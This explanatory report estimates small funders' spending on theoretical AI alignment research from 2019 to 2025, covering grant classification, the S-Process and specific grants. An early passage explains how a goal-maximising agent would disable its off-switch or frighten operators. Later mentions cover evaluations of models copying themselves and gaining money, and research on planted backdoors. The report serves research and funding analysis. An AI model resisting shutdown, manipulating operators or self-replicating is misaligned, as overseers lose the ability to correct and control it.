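# How much small funders spent on theoretical alignment research, 2019–2025

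## Theoretical alignment research and the funders who pay for it

AI alignment is the problem of designing AI systems that follow their users' intentions and benefit people. It is one part of AI safety, the wider effort to prevent harm from AI, which also includes policy work and training new researchers. Alignment researchers work at companies, universities and nonprofits, and some work independently with grant funding.

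Much alignment research is experimental. A researcher gives a trained model tasks, changes something in its training or examines its internal computations, and measures the result. Theorists use trained models only for illustration, if at all. They write definitions, prove theorems and build conceptual models to find out what it would take for an AI system to pursue what people intend. They often study an idealised "agent", meaning anything that picks its actions to bring about some outcome.

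Theoretical alignment research studies problems such as how to make an agent accept being switched off. An agent might expect a result worth 10 units if it finishes its task, and nothing if someone switches it off first. If it puts the chance of a switch-off at one in five, its expected result is 8, and disabling the switch would raise that to 10. An agent that simply maximises its expected result will therefore disable the switch whenever doing so reduces that result by less than 2. The designer can try to prevent this by crediting the agent with some amount *c* for being off. If *c* is below 10, the agent still gains by blocking the switch. If *c* is above 10, it gains by getting itself switched off, perhaps by frightening its operators. If *c* is exactly 10, it is indifferent and has no reason to keep the switch working. A theorist therefore asks whether any precisely stated goal would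 lead a capable agent both to leave the switch alone and to maintain it, and the answer would be a definition with a proof, or a proof that no such goal exists. An experimenter with the same worry would tell a trained model that it faces shutdown, give it the means to interfere, and count how often it does.

*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (McAleese, 2023) lists staff, compute, equipment and office space among the inputs that safety research needs. A theorist needs a salary and a desk but very little compute, so a grant of $100,000 can support a substantial amount of work. Theory therefore suits small funders, who seldom make large grants.

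### The funders

The Survival and Flourishing Fund mainly distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It started in 2019 with about $2 million that Tallinn had given to another charity, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. The fund describes itself as a "virtual fund": it organises applications, and panels with changing membership recommend grants for Tallinn and occasional other donors to pay. McAleese puts the fund's median AI safety grant at $100,000 and the mean at $274,000.

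Lightspeed Grants was a project of Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs the discussion forum LessWrong. Tallinn was again the main funder, and a panel of evaluators chose the grants. The organisers aimed to give away $5 million in their first round and received roughly 600 applications.

The Long-Term Future Fund is one of the four charitable funds that make up EA Funds, which grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. According to McAleese, about half the fund's money in 2022 came from direct donations and about 40 per cent from Open Philanthropy. A few fund managers choose the grants, which are small, with a median of $25,000 for AI safety. *July 2021*, a payout report by Bergal, Habryka and the other managers of the time, records $982,469 for 18 grantees, an average of about $55,000 each.

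Manifund is a crowdfunding site that Austin Chen started in 2023, where every project has a public page. Donors can fund projects directly, and Manifund also gives budgets to regrantors, who make grants at their own discretion. In 2025 it made 234 grants worth about $6 million, an average of about $26,000.

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is much larger than the other four. Its money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder, and Cari Tuna. Staff choose the grants, usually after doing their own research and without waiting for applications. In McAleese's data, the median AI safety grant is $257,000 and the mean is $1.67 million, so a few very large grants make up most of the total.

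Money also moves between these funders. Open Philanthropy gave the Long-Term Future Fund $3.1 million in 2023. Tallinn gave the same fund $675,000 through the first Survival and Flourishing Fund round of 2021 and $1,417,000 through the second. Adding up the funders' lists without adjusting for these transfers counts the money twice, once when the Long-Term Future Fund receives it and again when the fund grants it to a researcher.

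### One grant from application to public list

The Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL) is a small group that works on the mathematics of learning agents. Its grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round went through the usual stages.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommends funding only for registered charities and, in a few countries, companies. Before applying, a researcher or small group without charitable status must have an agreement with a fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives the grant on their behalf. CORAL's sponsor is Ashgro. According to Ashgro, a sponsored project legally becomes an Ashgro project and its leader becomes an Ashgro employee. Ashgro keeps a percentage of the funding, on a tiered scale that typically starts at 5 per cent.

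Applications can contain little detail. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF org funding application for 2021-H2* (2021) asked for a plan for impact in one to three sentences, with a limit of 1,000 characters. Under the 2026 rules, the application is also a request for a speculation grant, a quick payment made before the round ends. Tallinn or an adviser to the fund picks the "Speculators" who approve these requests. Their approval is in effect a requirement for evaluation, since according to the fund, more than 95 per cent of the applications that evaluators considered in past rounds already had a speculation grant. CORAL's speculation grant was $50,000.

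The fund's evaluators, whom it calls Recommenders, then assessed the applicants. In 2025 there were twelve, divided among a Main, a Freedom and a Fairness track. Each stated how much a further dollar would be worth at each applicant, and an algorithm, the S-Process, turned these judgements into grant amounts, which Tallinn could still adjust. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $47,000 for CORAL from the Main track, $71,000 from the Freedom track, nothing from the Fairness track and $22,000 from a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", a simulated evaluator that averages the real evaluators' inputs. The total of $140,000 includes the $50,000 speculation grant, which left $90,000 to pay.

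A separate grantmaking entity pays the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants. In many cases it is a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity whose holder directs where the donations go. The Survival and Flourishing Fund tells applicants to expect payment within about 20 business days, or one to three months later if a donor-advised fund has to make its own checks. The grant round before that takes six to eight months. The money for CORAL goes to Ashgro, which takes a percentage and employs the project's leader.

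The public sees one line in a cumulative list on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's website. It gives the round, Tallinn's name as the source, CORAL, $140,000, Ashgro as the receiving charity, and the purpose, "General support of Computational Rational Agents Laboratory". It leaves out the payment date, the speculation grant and the sponsor's fee. The line records a recommendation, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund warns that some recommendations may never become grants if Tallinn finds them too difficult or slow to complete. The list can also understate funding. James Payor, an independent researcher, had $210,000 in speculation money before the 2025 round recommended $202,000 for him, and the list shows the lower figure.

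### What the existing tallies count

Several people have added up grants like these, always for AI safety as a whole. McAleese calculated yearly totals of AI safety grants from the databases of Open Philanthropy and other large funds. He counts work on the risks of advanced AI and leaves out fairness, privacy, disinformation and effects on jobs. His cumulative totals, which appear to stop around the end of 2023, are about $336 million for Open Philanthropy, $53 million for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (including Lightspeed) and $10 million for the Long-Term Future Fund. He partly estimated the Long-Term Future Fund's total, judging that about two thirds of its 2023 grants concerned AI safety and scaling the total accordingly.

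He also removed Open Philanthropy's gifts to the Long-Term Future Fund to avoid double counting. He does not mention doing the same for Tallinn's gifts to the fund, so up to $2.1 million for 2021 may be counted twice.

The comments under the overview contain two estimates for 2024. One reader's table, built from projections and round guesses, totaled $189 million, including $80 million for Open Philanthropy and $30 million for the AI companies' own safety teams. McAleese then went through the 2024 grant data and reached $111.2 million. His figure is better for the philanthropic funders because it is based on recorded grants. He counted as AI safety only $13.2 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's $19.86 million and $4 million of the Long-Term Future Fund's $5.4 million.

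A digest of AI safety funders covers 2025. It was compiled in mid-2026 for people who want to apply for funding, donate or work in grantmaking. Its compiler calls the numbers best guesses from public information and warns that some money may appear under two funders. The table lists the digest's figures next to McAleese's.

| Funder | AI safety grants, 2023 | AI safety grants, 2024 | Digest's figure, 2025 |
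|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy / Coefficient Giving | $46M | $63.6M | $400M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $30M, with Lightspeed | $13.2M | $35M |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $4.3M | $4M | about $3M a year, a guess |
| Manifund | no figure | $1.5M | $6M |

The last column is not directly comparable with the other two. The $400 million is the sum of 226 publicly listed grants from two Coefficient Giving funds, one of which covers global catastrophic risks in general, so an unknown part of the apparent sixfold rise comes from the change of method. The figure for the Long-Term Future Fund is also weak, because its managers had not published a payout report for a long time.

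The $35 million figure for the Survival and Flourishing Fund is too high for AI safety alone. It matches the total for the 2025 round, which covered 89 organisations and included work on biosecurity, longevity and fertility. One observer assigned each organisation one or two causes, based on its website and its work over the previous two years. Counting only the organisations that clearly worked on AI gave a minimum of $28.2 million, and adding the full grants of those with AI as one of two causes gave a maximum of $30.6 million. The midpoint is $29.4 million, about 86 per cent of the round. These figures are for recommended grants, and the fund made $9.7 million of the round conditional on recipients raising money elsewhere.

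Nobody seems to have published a total for theory alone. The older estimates that McAleese collects, such as $9 million for 2017 and Toby Ord's $10 million to $50 million for 2020, also cover the whole field. None of these tallies can give a figure for theory, because they group grants by funder or cause rather than by kind of research. Reworking the data would not help much, since the funders' lists seldom record the kind of research either. One of McAleese's example grants, $1.5 million for Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell, is explicitly for "Alignment theory research." It came from the FTX Future Fund, which collapsed with its parent company in November 2022, and McAleese cautions that many of the fund's grants may never have reached the recipients.

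Funders' grant lists usually give a grant's purpose as "General support", which leaves the recipient free to spend the money on any of its activities. The lists therefore don't show how much of such a grant paid for theoretical research. For example, the Survival and Flourishing Fund gives this same purpose for its 2020 and 2025 entries for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit. The first entry is $543,000 in the second half of 2020, when MIRI's staff worked mainly on the mathematics of agents. The second is $1,607,000 in 2025, all of it a matching pledge, after MIRI had turned to policy and public communication. MIRI also had income that would not appear on any fund's list, including $15.6 million in cryptocurrency from one anonymous donor in 2021.

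The tallies do set a rough upper limit on spending on theory. By McAleese's count, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund and Manifund together spent $18.7 million on AI safety in 2024, and only part of that can have gone to theory. The total may miss a little theory spending, because a grant for abstract mathematics may not count as AI safety. The breakdown of the 2025 round by cause, for example, lists "math research" outside AI.

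## Deciding which grants count as theory

This report sorts each grant into one of three classes, by a rule that another person could apply to the funders' grant lists with much the same result. Core theory covers grants to people or groups whose main output is definitions, proofs or conceptual models of agents, goals or alignment. Mixed theory covers grants to groups that combine such work with experiments, training, policy or something else. All other grants count as neither. The core total includes only core theory. The broad total also includes mixed theory at full value, so what these recipients spent on theory should lie roughly between the two.

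### The questions and the counting conventions

The first check is whether the funder restricted the grant to one project. If so, that project determines the class, whatever else the host organisation does. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* (2022) lists $546,000 for AI Impacts, a project that studies how AI may develop, with MIRI as the receiving charity. This grant belongs in neither class, though someone searching the list for MIRI might count it as theory. The document also lists $170,000, through the Ronin Institute, for a project called "Technical Alignment Impossibility Proofs". That grant is core theory because the class depends on the method, not on whether the proofs would be good news.

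Most grants are general support, and we classify these by the recipient's main publications in the year of the round. Publications are a better guide than mission statements, which change slowly and tend to cover everything an organisation might one day do. This method works poorly for groups that keep their research private.

Some groups publish mathematics and experiments together. Their work counts as experimental if the main finding is a measurement of what a trained model does or contains, however much mathematics went into choosing the measurement.

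A grant counts in the year of its funding round, even if the money arrived months later or paid for several years of work. Amounts are in nominal dollars. US consumer prices rose by roughly a quarter between 2019 and 2025, so a 2019 grant bought more research than an equal grant in 2025. Matching pledges are counted separately from other grants because a recipient that fails to raise the outside money may never receive them. Pass-through money counts once, when the last funder in the chain makes its grant.

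The convention on years can put a lot of money in the wrong category. Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Center — General Support (November 2022)* (2022) records $1.25 million over two years for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a Berkeley nonprofit that then had both theorists and a team testing AI models. The testing team left about 13 months into the grant. If ARC spent the money evenly, roughly $570,000 of it supported an organisation that did almost only theory, yet the whole grant counts as mixed theory for 2022. Splitting every multi-year grant by month would be more accurate, but the small funders' lists seldom give a grant's intended length.

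### MIRI, 2019 to 2025

MIRI's grants from 2019 and 2020 are the hardest to classify. From 2013 its main research was "agent foundations", the mathematics of idealised agents. In 2017 its staff took up new directions, which MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) describes in general terms. They were building software to test their intuitions, much of it in Haskell, a programming language suited to formal reasoning about code. They also wanted a new basis for optimisation to replace gradient descent, which trains today's neural networks by adjusting their internal numbers in small steps to reduce errors.

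Grants to MIRI are hard to classify because it decided to keep most results internal unless there was a specific reason to release them. Its leaders thought that writing for outsiders took time from research, and that a better understanding of optimisation might also help others build more powerful systems. They acknowledged that donors would find it harder to judge whether the work deserved support.

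By December 2020, the new directions had "largely failed", according to MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) lists the year's public research, which it calls "unrepresentative of our research as a whole". Nearly all of this public research was theory. Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames describe agents without assuming a fixed boundary between agent and environment. Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, deals with reasoning when the truth may not be among the hypotheses considered. Evan Hubinger compared eleven proposals for building safe AI with current methods and studied some of them using computational complexity theory.

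The public work therefore suggests that MIRI was doing core theory. The private work doesn't clearly contradict this, because MIRI's programmers wanted an alternative to trained models and were not studying them. MIRI described the aim of this work as "deconfusion", which was also the aim of its mathematics. Its grants from 2019 and 2020 therefore count as core theory.

The case against counting these grants as core theory is fairly strong, though. In its strategy update, MIRI (2024) called the 2017–2020 directions "engineering-heavy" and said they had been its primary focus. Someone who gave that description more weight than the publications would move the grants to mixed theory. The broad total would stay the same, but the core total for 2020 would fall by more than half a million dollars from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's second round alone.

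Later years are easier to classify. In 2021 and 2022 MIRI's leaders looked for better plans, wrote up their general views on the danger from AI, and supported both agent foundations and the 2017 programme on a smaller scale. The agent foundations team stayed the same size. In 2023 policy and communications became priorities, but the agent foundations team remained, so MIRI counts as mixed theory from 2021 through the first half of 2024.

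The agent foundations team left MIRI at the end of June 2024. According to MIRI's newsletter, Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had become increasingly pessimistic that its work could yield significant results in time. A member of MIRI's communications staff, replying to a post by Roko on the Effective Altruism Forum, wrote that some alignment research continued at MIRI, "though much less than before". Because the theorists had left and the remaining research was a minor activity, MIRI belongs in neither class from the second half of 2024, and the large matching pledge of 2025 adds nothing to either total.

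Garrabrant and his colleagues planned to continue their work as independent researchers, and ALTER (2024), an Israeli nonprofit, reported that its American sister project had hired Appel. After mid-2024, grants for the kind of mathematics MIRI used to publish may therefore be listed under an individual, a new group or a fiscal sponsor.

### ARC and its evaluations team

ARC's first technical report, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (December 2021), is core theory by any reasonable definition. Paul Christiano founded ARC that year, and a board member described it in *AI alignment research links* as "a two-person organization" around the time the report appeared. The report is about how to train an AI system to tell people what it knows when they cannot check the answer. ARC looked for any plausible story in which a proposed training algorithm eventually fails. As ARC explains, this allows its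 researchers to rule out most algorithms without implementing them, at the risk of missing approaches that would work on realistic models.

In 2022 Beth Barnes ran a second project at ARC, which tested whether existing language models could gain power or money for themselves. *Help ARC evaluate capabilities of current language models (still need people)* (Barnes, 2022) describes work for contractors, who would simulate an environment for a model while it tried to earn money and copy itself. The project was plainly a study of trained models. Barnes reported to Christiano, but ARC described the project as "mostly siloed" from the rest of the organisation.

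The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2022 grant to ARC was for general support, so it could have paid for theory or evaluations. ARC's evaluations team announced its departure in September 2023 and became a separate nonprofit, METR, that December. Grants to ARC from the 2022 and 2023 rounds therefore count as mixed theory, and grants to METR count as neither theory nor mixed theory.

ARC's work after the split counts as theory, even though it was still about neural networks, because its researchers want a formal account of what it means to explain a network's behaviour. They want to use this account to tell when an unusual input might produce something dangerous. One paper from this period is about a formal notion of backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model. ARC describes its focus as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability, which works out how a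 network computes its outputs, with formal verification, which proves that a program meets a specification.

ARC counts as core theory in 2024 and 2025. Although it also published a post on estimating the probability of rare outputs in language models, it mainly produced definitions and mathematical arguments about networks in general. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account of two weeks there in late 2025, mentions its reputation for being "unusually theoretical and abstract".

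| Year of round | MIRI | ARC |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2020 | Core theory | Did not exist |
| 2021 | Mixed theory | Core theory |
| 2022–2023 | Mixed theory | Mixed theory |
| 2024 | Mixed theory to June, then neither | Core theory |
| 2025 | Neither | Core theory |

### Groups that mix mathematics with other work

Timaeus starts from singular learning theory, a branch of mathematical statistics about models in which many parameter settings give the same behaviour. The theory supplies quantities that should change when a network learns something new, and Timaeus's researchers estimate them in real networks during training. Simplex's researchers similarly use a mathematical theory of prediction to work out what pattern a network's internal states should form if it predicts its data well, then train small networks and look for that pattern.

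Both groups count as mixed because a large part of what they publish is measurements on trained networks. There is a fair argument for calling both core theory, since they need the mathematics to know what to measure.

Researchers at the Topos Institute work on applied category theory, a mathematics of how parts combine into larger systems, and apply it to scientific modelling and software as well as to AI. Almost all of this work is theoretical, but only some of it is about alignment. General support for Topos therefore counts as mixed theory. The broad total includes mixed-theory grants in full, so it will overstate what alignment received. A grant to Topos restricted to a project on the mathematics of safe AI could count as core theory.

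ALTER works on both mathematics and policy. Its mid-2024 update covers AI audit standards and a meeting about standard-setting, as well as its support for learning-theoretic alignment, the kind of work Kosoy and Appel do.

Events and training programmes need similar treatment. *April 2023* (Bergal, 2023) lists a Long-Term Future Fund grant of $72,000 for a "research and networking retreat" for the winners of ARC's contest on eliciting latent knowledge. The winners had submitted ideas on a theoretical problem, but part of the money paid for networking, so the retreat counts as mixed. The same page lists $316,000 for SERI MATS, an eight-week programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors. Its description does not mention theory, so it counts as neither, although some of its scholars may well have done theoretical work.

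### Three ways to count a mixed group

The broad total includes the full amount of grants that fund both theory and other work, and the core total excludes these grants. They could also be counted in part, but that requires estimating how much of each group's staff or published output was devoted to theory.

ARC's grant of $2,179,000 from the second 2022 round shows how far apart the answers can be. In September 2022 the evaluations side consisted of Barnes and three or four contractors or interns. If the theory side still had the two people it had around the end of 2021, it made up two of the six or seven people, and its share of the grant by headcount was between about $623,000 and $726,000.

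Contractors and interns usually cost less than permanent researchers. If each cost half as much, theory's share would rise to between $872,000 and $968,000. Barnes was also trying to hire three to ten more contractors. If ten joined the existing four, only two of the 17 people would work on theory, and theory's share would be 2/17 if everyone cost the same.

| How the grant counts | Amount for theory |
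|---|---|
| In full | $2,179,000 |
| Not at all | $0 |
| By headcount, two of six or seven | $623,000–$726,000 |
| By headcount, contractors at half cost | $872,000–$968,000 |
| By headcount, after ten more contractors | $256,000 |

These figures are only illustrative because the two headcounts are about nine months apart, ARC may have hired more theorists in between, and Christiano supervised both sides.

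Splitting the money by published output instead would assign nearly all of it to theory. ARC's theorists had published a long technical report, while much of what the evaluations team made public in 2022 was project descriptions and calls for staff. The evaluations team also said it would sometimes withhold work to avoid causing harm, so its output understates its activity. Salaries are a large cost for such groups, so staff numbers follow spending more closely and are the better basis where someone has recorded them.

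For any one grant, counting a share based on staff or output is more realistic than counting all or none of it, but the share depends on guesses that differ from group to group. A reader who doubts the broad total can remove a single recipient and see how the total changes. A total built from twenty separate percentages is much harder to check.

### The Shallow Review's categories

The most detailed public classification of alignment research is an annual series of posts by Arb Research, a consultancy. The third, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), sorts the year's papers and posts into research agendas under broad headings. The "Theory" heading has nine agendas containing 65 papers and posts, out of roughly 800 links in the whole review. The table compares these nine with three borderline agendas from other headings. The last column shows how a group working mainly on each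 agenda would be classified.

| Entry | Heading in the review | Outputs, 2025 | Class here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | Theory | 10 | Core |
| Tiling agents | Theory | 4 | Core |
| High-actuation spaces | Theory | 7 | Core |
| Asymptotic guarantees | Theory | 4 | Core |
| Heuristic explanations | Theory | 5 | Core |
| Behavior alignment theory | Theory | 10 | Core |
| Other corrigibility | Theory | 9 | Mixed |
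| Natural abstractions | Theory | 10 | Core |
| The learning-theoretic agenda | Theory | 6 | Core |
| Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability | White-box safety | 14 | Mixed |
| Representation structure and geometry | White-box safety | 13 | Mixed |
| Theory for aligning multiple AIs | Multi-agent first | 12 | Core if about agents in general |

The two classifications agree on most of the core. ARC's work falls under heuristic explanations and CORAL's under the learning-theoretic agenda. The work of John Wentworth and David Lorell, two independent researchers, falls under natural abstractions, a theory of why different minds should arrive at similar concepts. "Tiling agents", one of MIRI's old problems, is about whether an agent that modifies itself or builds a successor will preserve its goals.

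"Other corrigibility" fits less well because the entry includes tests and reporting channels as well as formal work. Corrigibility is an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. The review's "white-box safety" category includes both interpretability and the kinds of work that Timaeus and Simplex do, which supports keeping both organizations out of the core total.

The review could not replace the rule because it sorts research, while funders pay people or organisations. One group may work on several agendas in a year. The accompanying website, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, also gives each agenda a "general approach", such as engineering, but this label does not describe the people who received a grant.

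The output counts also need some caution. The review's compilers spent about two hours on each entry and say they mostly capture work that is easy to write a paper about, so early theoretical work is probably under-represented. Someone who appears to work at AE Studio pointed out in a comment that the review had listed the company's work under titles that did not exist. That entry has nothing to do with theory, but a count of ten outputs is best read as "about ten". A recipient's absence from the review is also only weak evidence that it did no theory.

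### A narrower or a wider boundary

The classifier counts conceptual models as theory, along with definitions and proofs. The case for a stricter rule is that essays about what goals are, or why a training method might fail, vary a great deal in precision, and it is hard to say where research ends and commentary begins. But counting only definitions and proofs would exclude Hubinger's comparison of eleven proposals and possibly *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. MIRI argued in its 2018 update that precise statements come late. Michael Faraday understood a great deal about electromagnetism before James Clerk Maxwell put it into equations, and MIRI thought alignment was still at the earlier stage. A strict rule would miss most of the work that leads up to proofs, which the funders were clearly paying for too.

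The case for a wider boundary is strongest for research on cooperation between agents. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced a paper by Andrew Critch on programs that can read each other's source code. If two such programs each cooperate only when they can prove that the other will, the condition looks circular, and one might expect both to refuse.

Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, solves this problem. If a formal system can prove that "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can prove the statement itself. Take the statement that both programs cooperate. If it were provable, each program would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. The formal system the programs use can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem the statement is provable, and they cooperate. Critch's version covers programs that can only search for proofs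 up to a limited length.

Theorems about cooperation between idealised agents count as core theory, even though the review would probably put some of them under its multi-agent heading. MIRI's 2018 update lists one such result among the achievements of its agent foundations research. Experiments in which language models bargain with each other do not count, because their subject is trained models. Advice to governments or companies on how to cooperate does not count either.

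Counting all 39 outputs in the table's last three entries as theory would increase the review's total of 65 by 60 per cent, though these numbers don't show how much money was behind each output.

AI ethics is further from the core, but it raises conceptual questions about alignment, such as whose intentions an AI system should follow and what to do when people disagree. The review has an entry called "Aligned to who?" for technical work on these questions. A grant for a formal model of how to combine conflicting values would count as core theory.

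Grants with "ethics" in the description usually pay for something much broader than theory. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $38,000 for the organisers of the 2022 AIES conference, an academic meeting on AI, ethics and society. The grant is listed only as general support, and the conference also covers fairness, privacy and regulation, so it counts as neither theory nor mixed theory. Moving it into mixed theory would add $38,000 to the broad total, far less than the effect of a single classification decision about ARC in 2022.

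## The Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant list

The Survival and Flourishing Fund keeps one cumulative list of its recommendations since 2019. Forty-eight rows from the 2019 to 2025 rounds count as theory under the classification rule. They total about $3.1 million counting only core theory, or about $13.1 million counting mixed theory in full. More than half of the core money came from the 2025 round. About $1.6 million of the $13.1 million is matching pledges.

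Most of these amounts came from the S-Process, in which a project can receive a substantial grant even if most evaluators see little value in it. This can help theoretical research, which a few evaluators value highly.

### How the S-Process divides the money

The S-Process, short for "Simulation Process", keeps the Recommenders' judgements separate, whereas a conventional grant committee discusses an application until its members agree on a sum. For every applicant, each Recommender sets the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would do no good, and the shape of the curve between the two. This curve is called a marginal utility function. The donor draws similar curves for the Recommenders, showing the value of letting each person direct the first dollar and how quickly that value falls as that person directs more.

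Suppose a donor has $200,000 and trusts two Recommenders, Ana and Ben, equally, so each directs $100,000. Two hypothetical groups apply for grants. Lemma is a pair of mathematicians, and Probe tests trained models. Ana values the first dollar to Lemma at 1, and the value of each further dollar falls linearly to zero at $80,000. She values the first dollar to Probe at 0.5, falling to zero at $200,000. Ben sees no value in funding Lemma, and he values the first dollar to Probe at 1, falling to zero at $200,000.

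In a simplified version of the simulation, Ana and Ben take turns giving away a dollar. Each gives it to the group where they think it is worth most, given what that group has already received from both of them. Ana starts with Lemma and Ben with Probe. Once Ana has given Lemma $50,000 and Ben has given Probe $50,000, the next dollar is worth 1 − 50/80 = 0.375 to Ana at Lemma and 0.5 − 50/400 = 0.375 at Probe.

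From this point, Ana keeps her values for Lemma and Probe equal. Her value for Lemma falls five times as fast as her value for Probe, so Probe must receive $5 for every $1 that goes to Lemma. Ben's money already goes to Probe, so for every $3 he gives, Ana gives $2 to Probe and $1 to Lemma.

| Total spent | Ana's money | Ben's money | Lemma has | Probe has |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $50,000 to Lemma | $50,000 to Probe | $50,000 | $50,000 |
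| $200,000 | $66,667 to Lemma, $33,333 to Probe | $100,000 to Probe | $66,667 | $133,333 |

Ben's low opinion of Lemma has little effect on its grant, because he has no veto and Ana can spend her share as she likes. A single evaluator who averaged the two sets of curves would have given Lemma only $50,000. The grant also depends on how much the donor trusts each evaluator. If Ben directed $150,000 and Ana $50,000, Ana would spend her whole share on Lemma, which would again receive $50,000.

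The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement* describes this as deliberate. The process favours projects that at least one Recommender is excited to fund over those that every Recommender is excited to fund. The donors can also make grants the process did not endorse. A row in the 2025 list may differ from the simulation's result because of Tallinn's final adjustments.

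### Speculation grants

Speculation grants began in 2022. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was one of the first people invited to approve them. In *Win a Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant!* (2022), he told his readers that Tallinn was giving him $200,000 to distribute to charities as he saw fit. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement* puts the first group at about 20 people with about $4 million between them. By February 2025 there were about 40 Speculators with about $20 million, according to *SFF's Speculation Grants Program* (2025).

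The fund deducts this early money from the later recommendation, as it did for CORAL. If an applicant has received $Y from Speculators and the round recommends $Z, the fund pays a further max(0, Z − Y). When Y is larger than Z, as it was for James Payor, the applicant keeps the excess, which the cumulative list leaves out. In 2025 the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute received a speculation grant of $235,000, and the round recommended $85,000. Because of these two cases, the 2025 theory rows understate what applicants received by $158,000, of which $8,000 is core.

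Speculators also have an incentive to predict which grants the Recommenders will value, because after each round the fund adjusts a Speculator's budget according to how the Recommenders value the grants that person approved. In the fund's own example, a Speculator with a $200,000 budget approves a $50,000 grant, leaving $150,000. The Recommenders judge the grant to be worth as much as $33,000 of the best spending in the round, and Tallinn decides to add three times that value, $99,000, to the budget, bringing it to $249,000. If the Recommenders had seen no value in the grant, the budget would have stayed at $150,000.

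MIRI's Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who know theoretical alignment research well, are both on the public list of Speculators. Soares was also a Recommender in 2025. When the fund evaluates the grants of a Speculator who is also a Recommender, it leaves that person's values out of the calculation.

A few early speculation grants are missing from the cumulative list, including $250,000 for an organisation called Silent Cry. Judging by the names, none of the missing grants paid for theory. The Topos Institute received a $50,000 speculation grant in 2022 and two much larger recommendations later that year. Under the deduction rule, one of them should already include the $50,000, so adding it would count it twice.

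### Matching pledges

Matching pledges started in the 2025 round. An applicant who opts in chooses a baseline amount to receive as an ordinary grant, a target for outside donations and a matching rate. *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* gives the example of an institute that asks for a baseline of $35,000 and hopes to raise $50,000, matched at two to one, so its pledge can be at most $100,000. If the institute is recommended for $20,000, all of it is an ordinary grant. If it is recommended for $100,000, it gets $35,000 as an ordinary grant and a pledge of $65,000. If it is recommended for $250,000, the pledge is capped at $100,000 and the other $150,000 is an ordinary grant.

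Opting in also raises the recommendation. The algorithm estimates how much extra value the outside donations would bring and multiplies every Recommender's curve for that applicant accordingly. A pledge that requires more outside money per dollar from the fund gets a bigger boost. So the recommendation for a group with a large pledge is probably higher than it would have been without one, and part of it may never be paid.

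Recipients can claim part of a pledge, with a minimum of $10,000 in matching funds per quarter. The latest deadline a 2025 applicant could choose was 30 September 2026, so all the deadlines have passed. However, the cumulative list still gives the pledges in full and has no column for the amount claimed.

Six mixed recipients have matching pledges, but no core recipient does. The group most dependent on matching is Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems (PIBBSS), a programme that brings researchers from other sciences into alignment. Of its $1,014,000 recommendation, $994,000 was a pledge, and the remaining $20,000 was a speculation grant it already had. The same is true of Timaeus and ALTER on a smaller scale. For all three, the round's only new money was a pledge that depended on other donors.

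A double dagger marks pledges in the list. The same symbol appears in the row for the 2024 theory grant for Sam Eisenstat, a mathematician who had worked at MIRI, next to the names of the two charities that received the money. The whole amount still counts as an ordinary grant, because pledges did not exist in 2024 and the equivalent 2025 row uses a different symbol for a split between charities.

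### The Initiative Committee

Some grants in the list came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's Initiative Committee rather than the S-Process. According to the fund's *Initiative Committee*, the committee hosts discussions between Tallinn, the fund's advisers Andrew Critch and Eric Rogstad, and two to five anonymous voters who approve or reject each grant. It takes no applications and instead approaches people whose work it wants to support.

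The committee's grants for 2024 total about $16.6 million. Only $400,000 went to a theory recipient, the Topos Institute, which received $100,000 for general support and $300,000 to develop CatColab. CatColab is software for building formal models, and it is based on the institute's mathematics. This report counts the CatColab grant as mixed theory, which is generous. A stricter reader could treat it as software development and subtract $300,000 from the broad total.

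### The theory grants, round by round

The fund distributed $1.8 million in two rounds in 2019. The only theory grant was $50,000 to the Median Group, a small nonprofit with varied research interests, and the grant counts as mixed.

In 2020 MIRI was the only core recipient. The list gives a separate row for each source of money in that year's first round, so MIRI's funding is split across three rows, with $280,000 from Tallinn, $40,000 from the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb and $20,000 from the fund's own donor-advised fund. MIRI received another $543,000 in the second round, for a total of $883,000 that year. Tallinn and McCaleb also gave the Topos Institute $295,000 in "Conditional Support", but the list does not give the condition.

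The list has no core grants for 2021, and the only mixed one is $450,000 for Topos. The fund still gave substantial amounts that year, but its larger grants went to forecasting and strategy groups, the rationality movement, other funders and several groups whose work was close to the boundary of what counts as theory.

Grants for theory in the broad sense peaked in 2022, at almost $4.5 million. ARC received $2,179,000, nearly half of that. Topos received $1,050,000 over two rounds, and the Alignment of Complex Systems research group (ACS), which studies systems made up of many interacting AIs and people, received $425,000. The only core grant was $170,000 for "Technical Alignment Impossibility Proofs".

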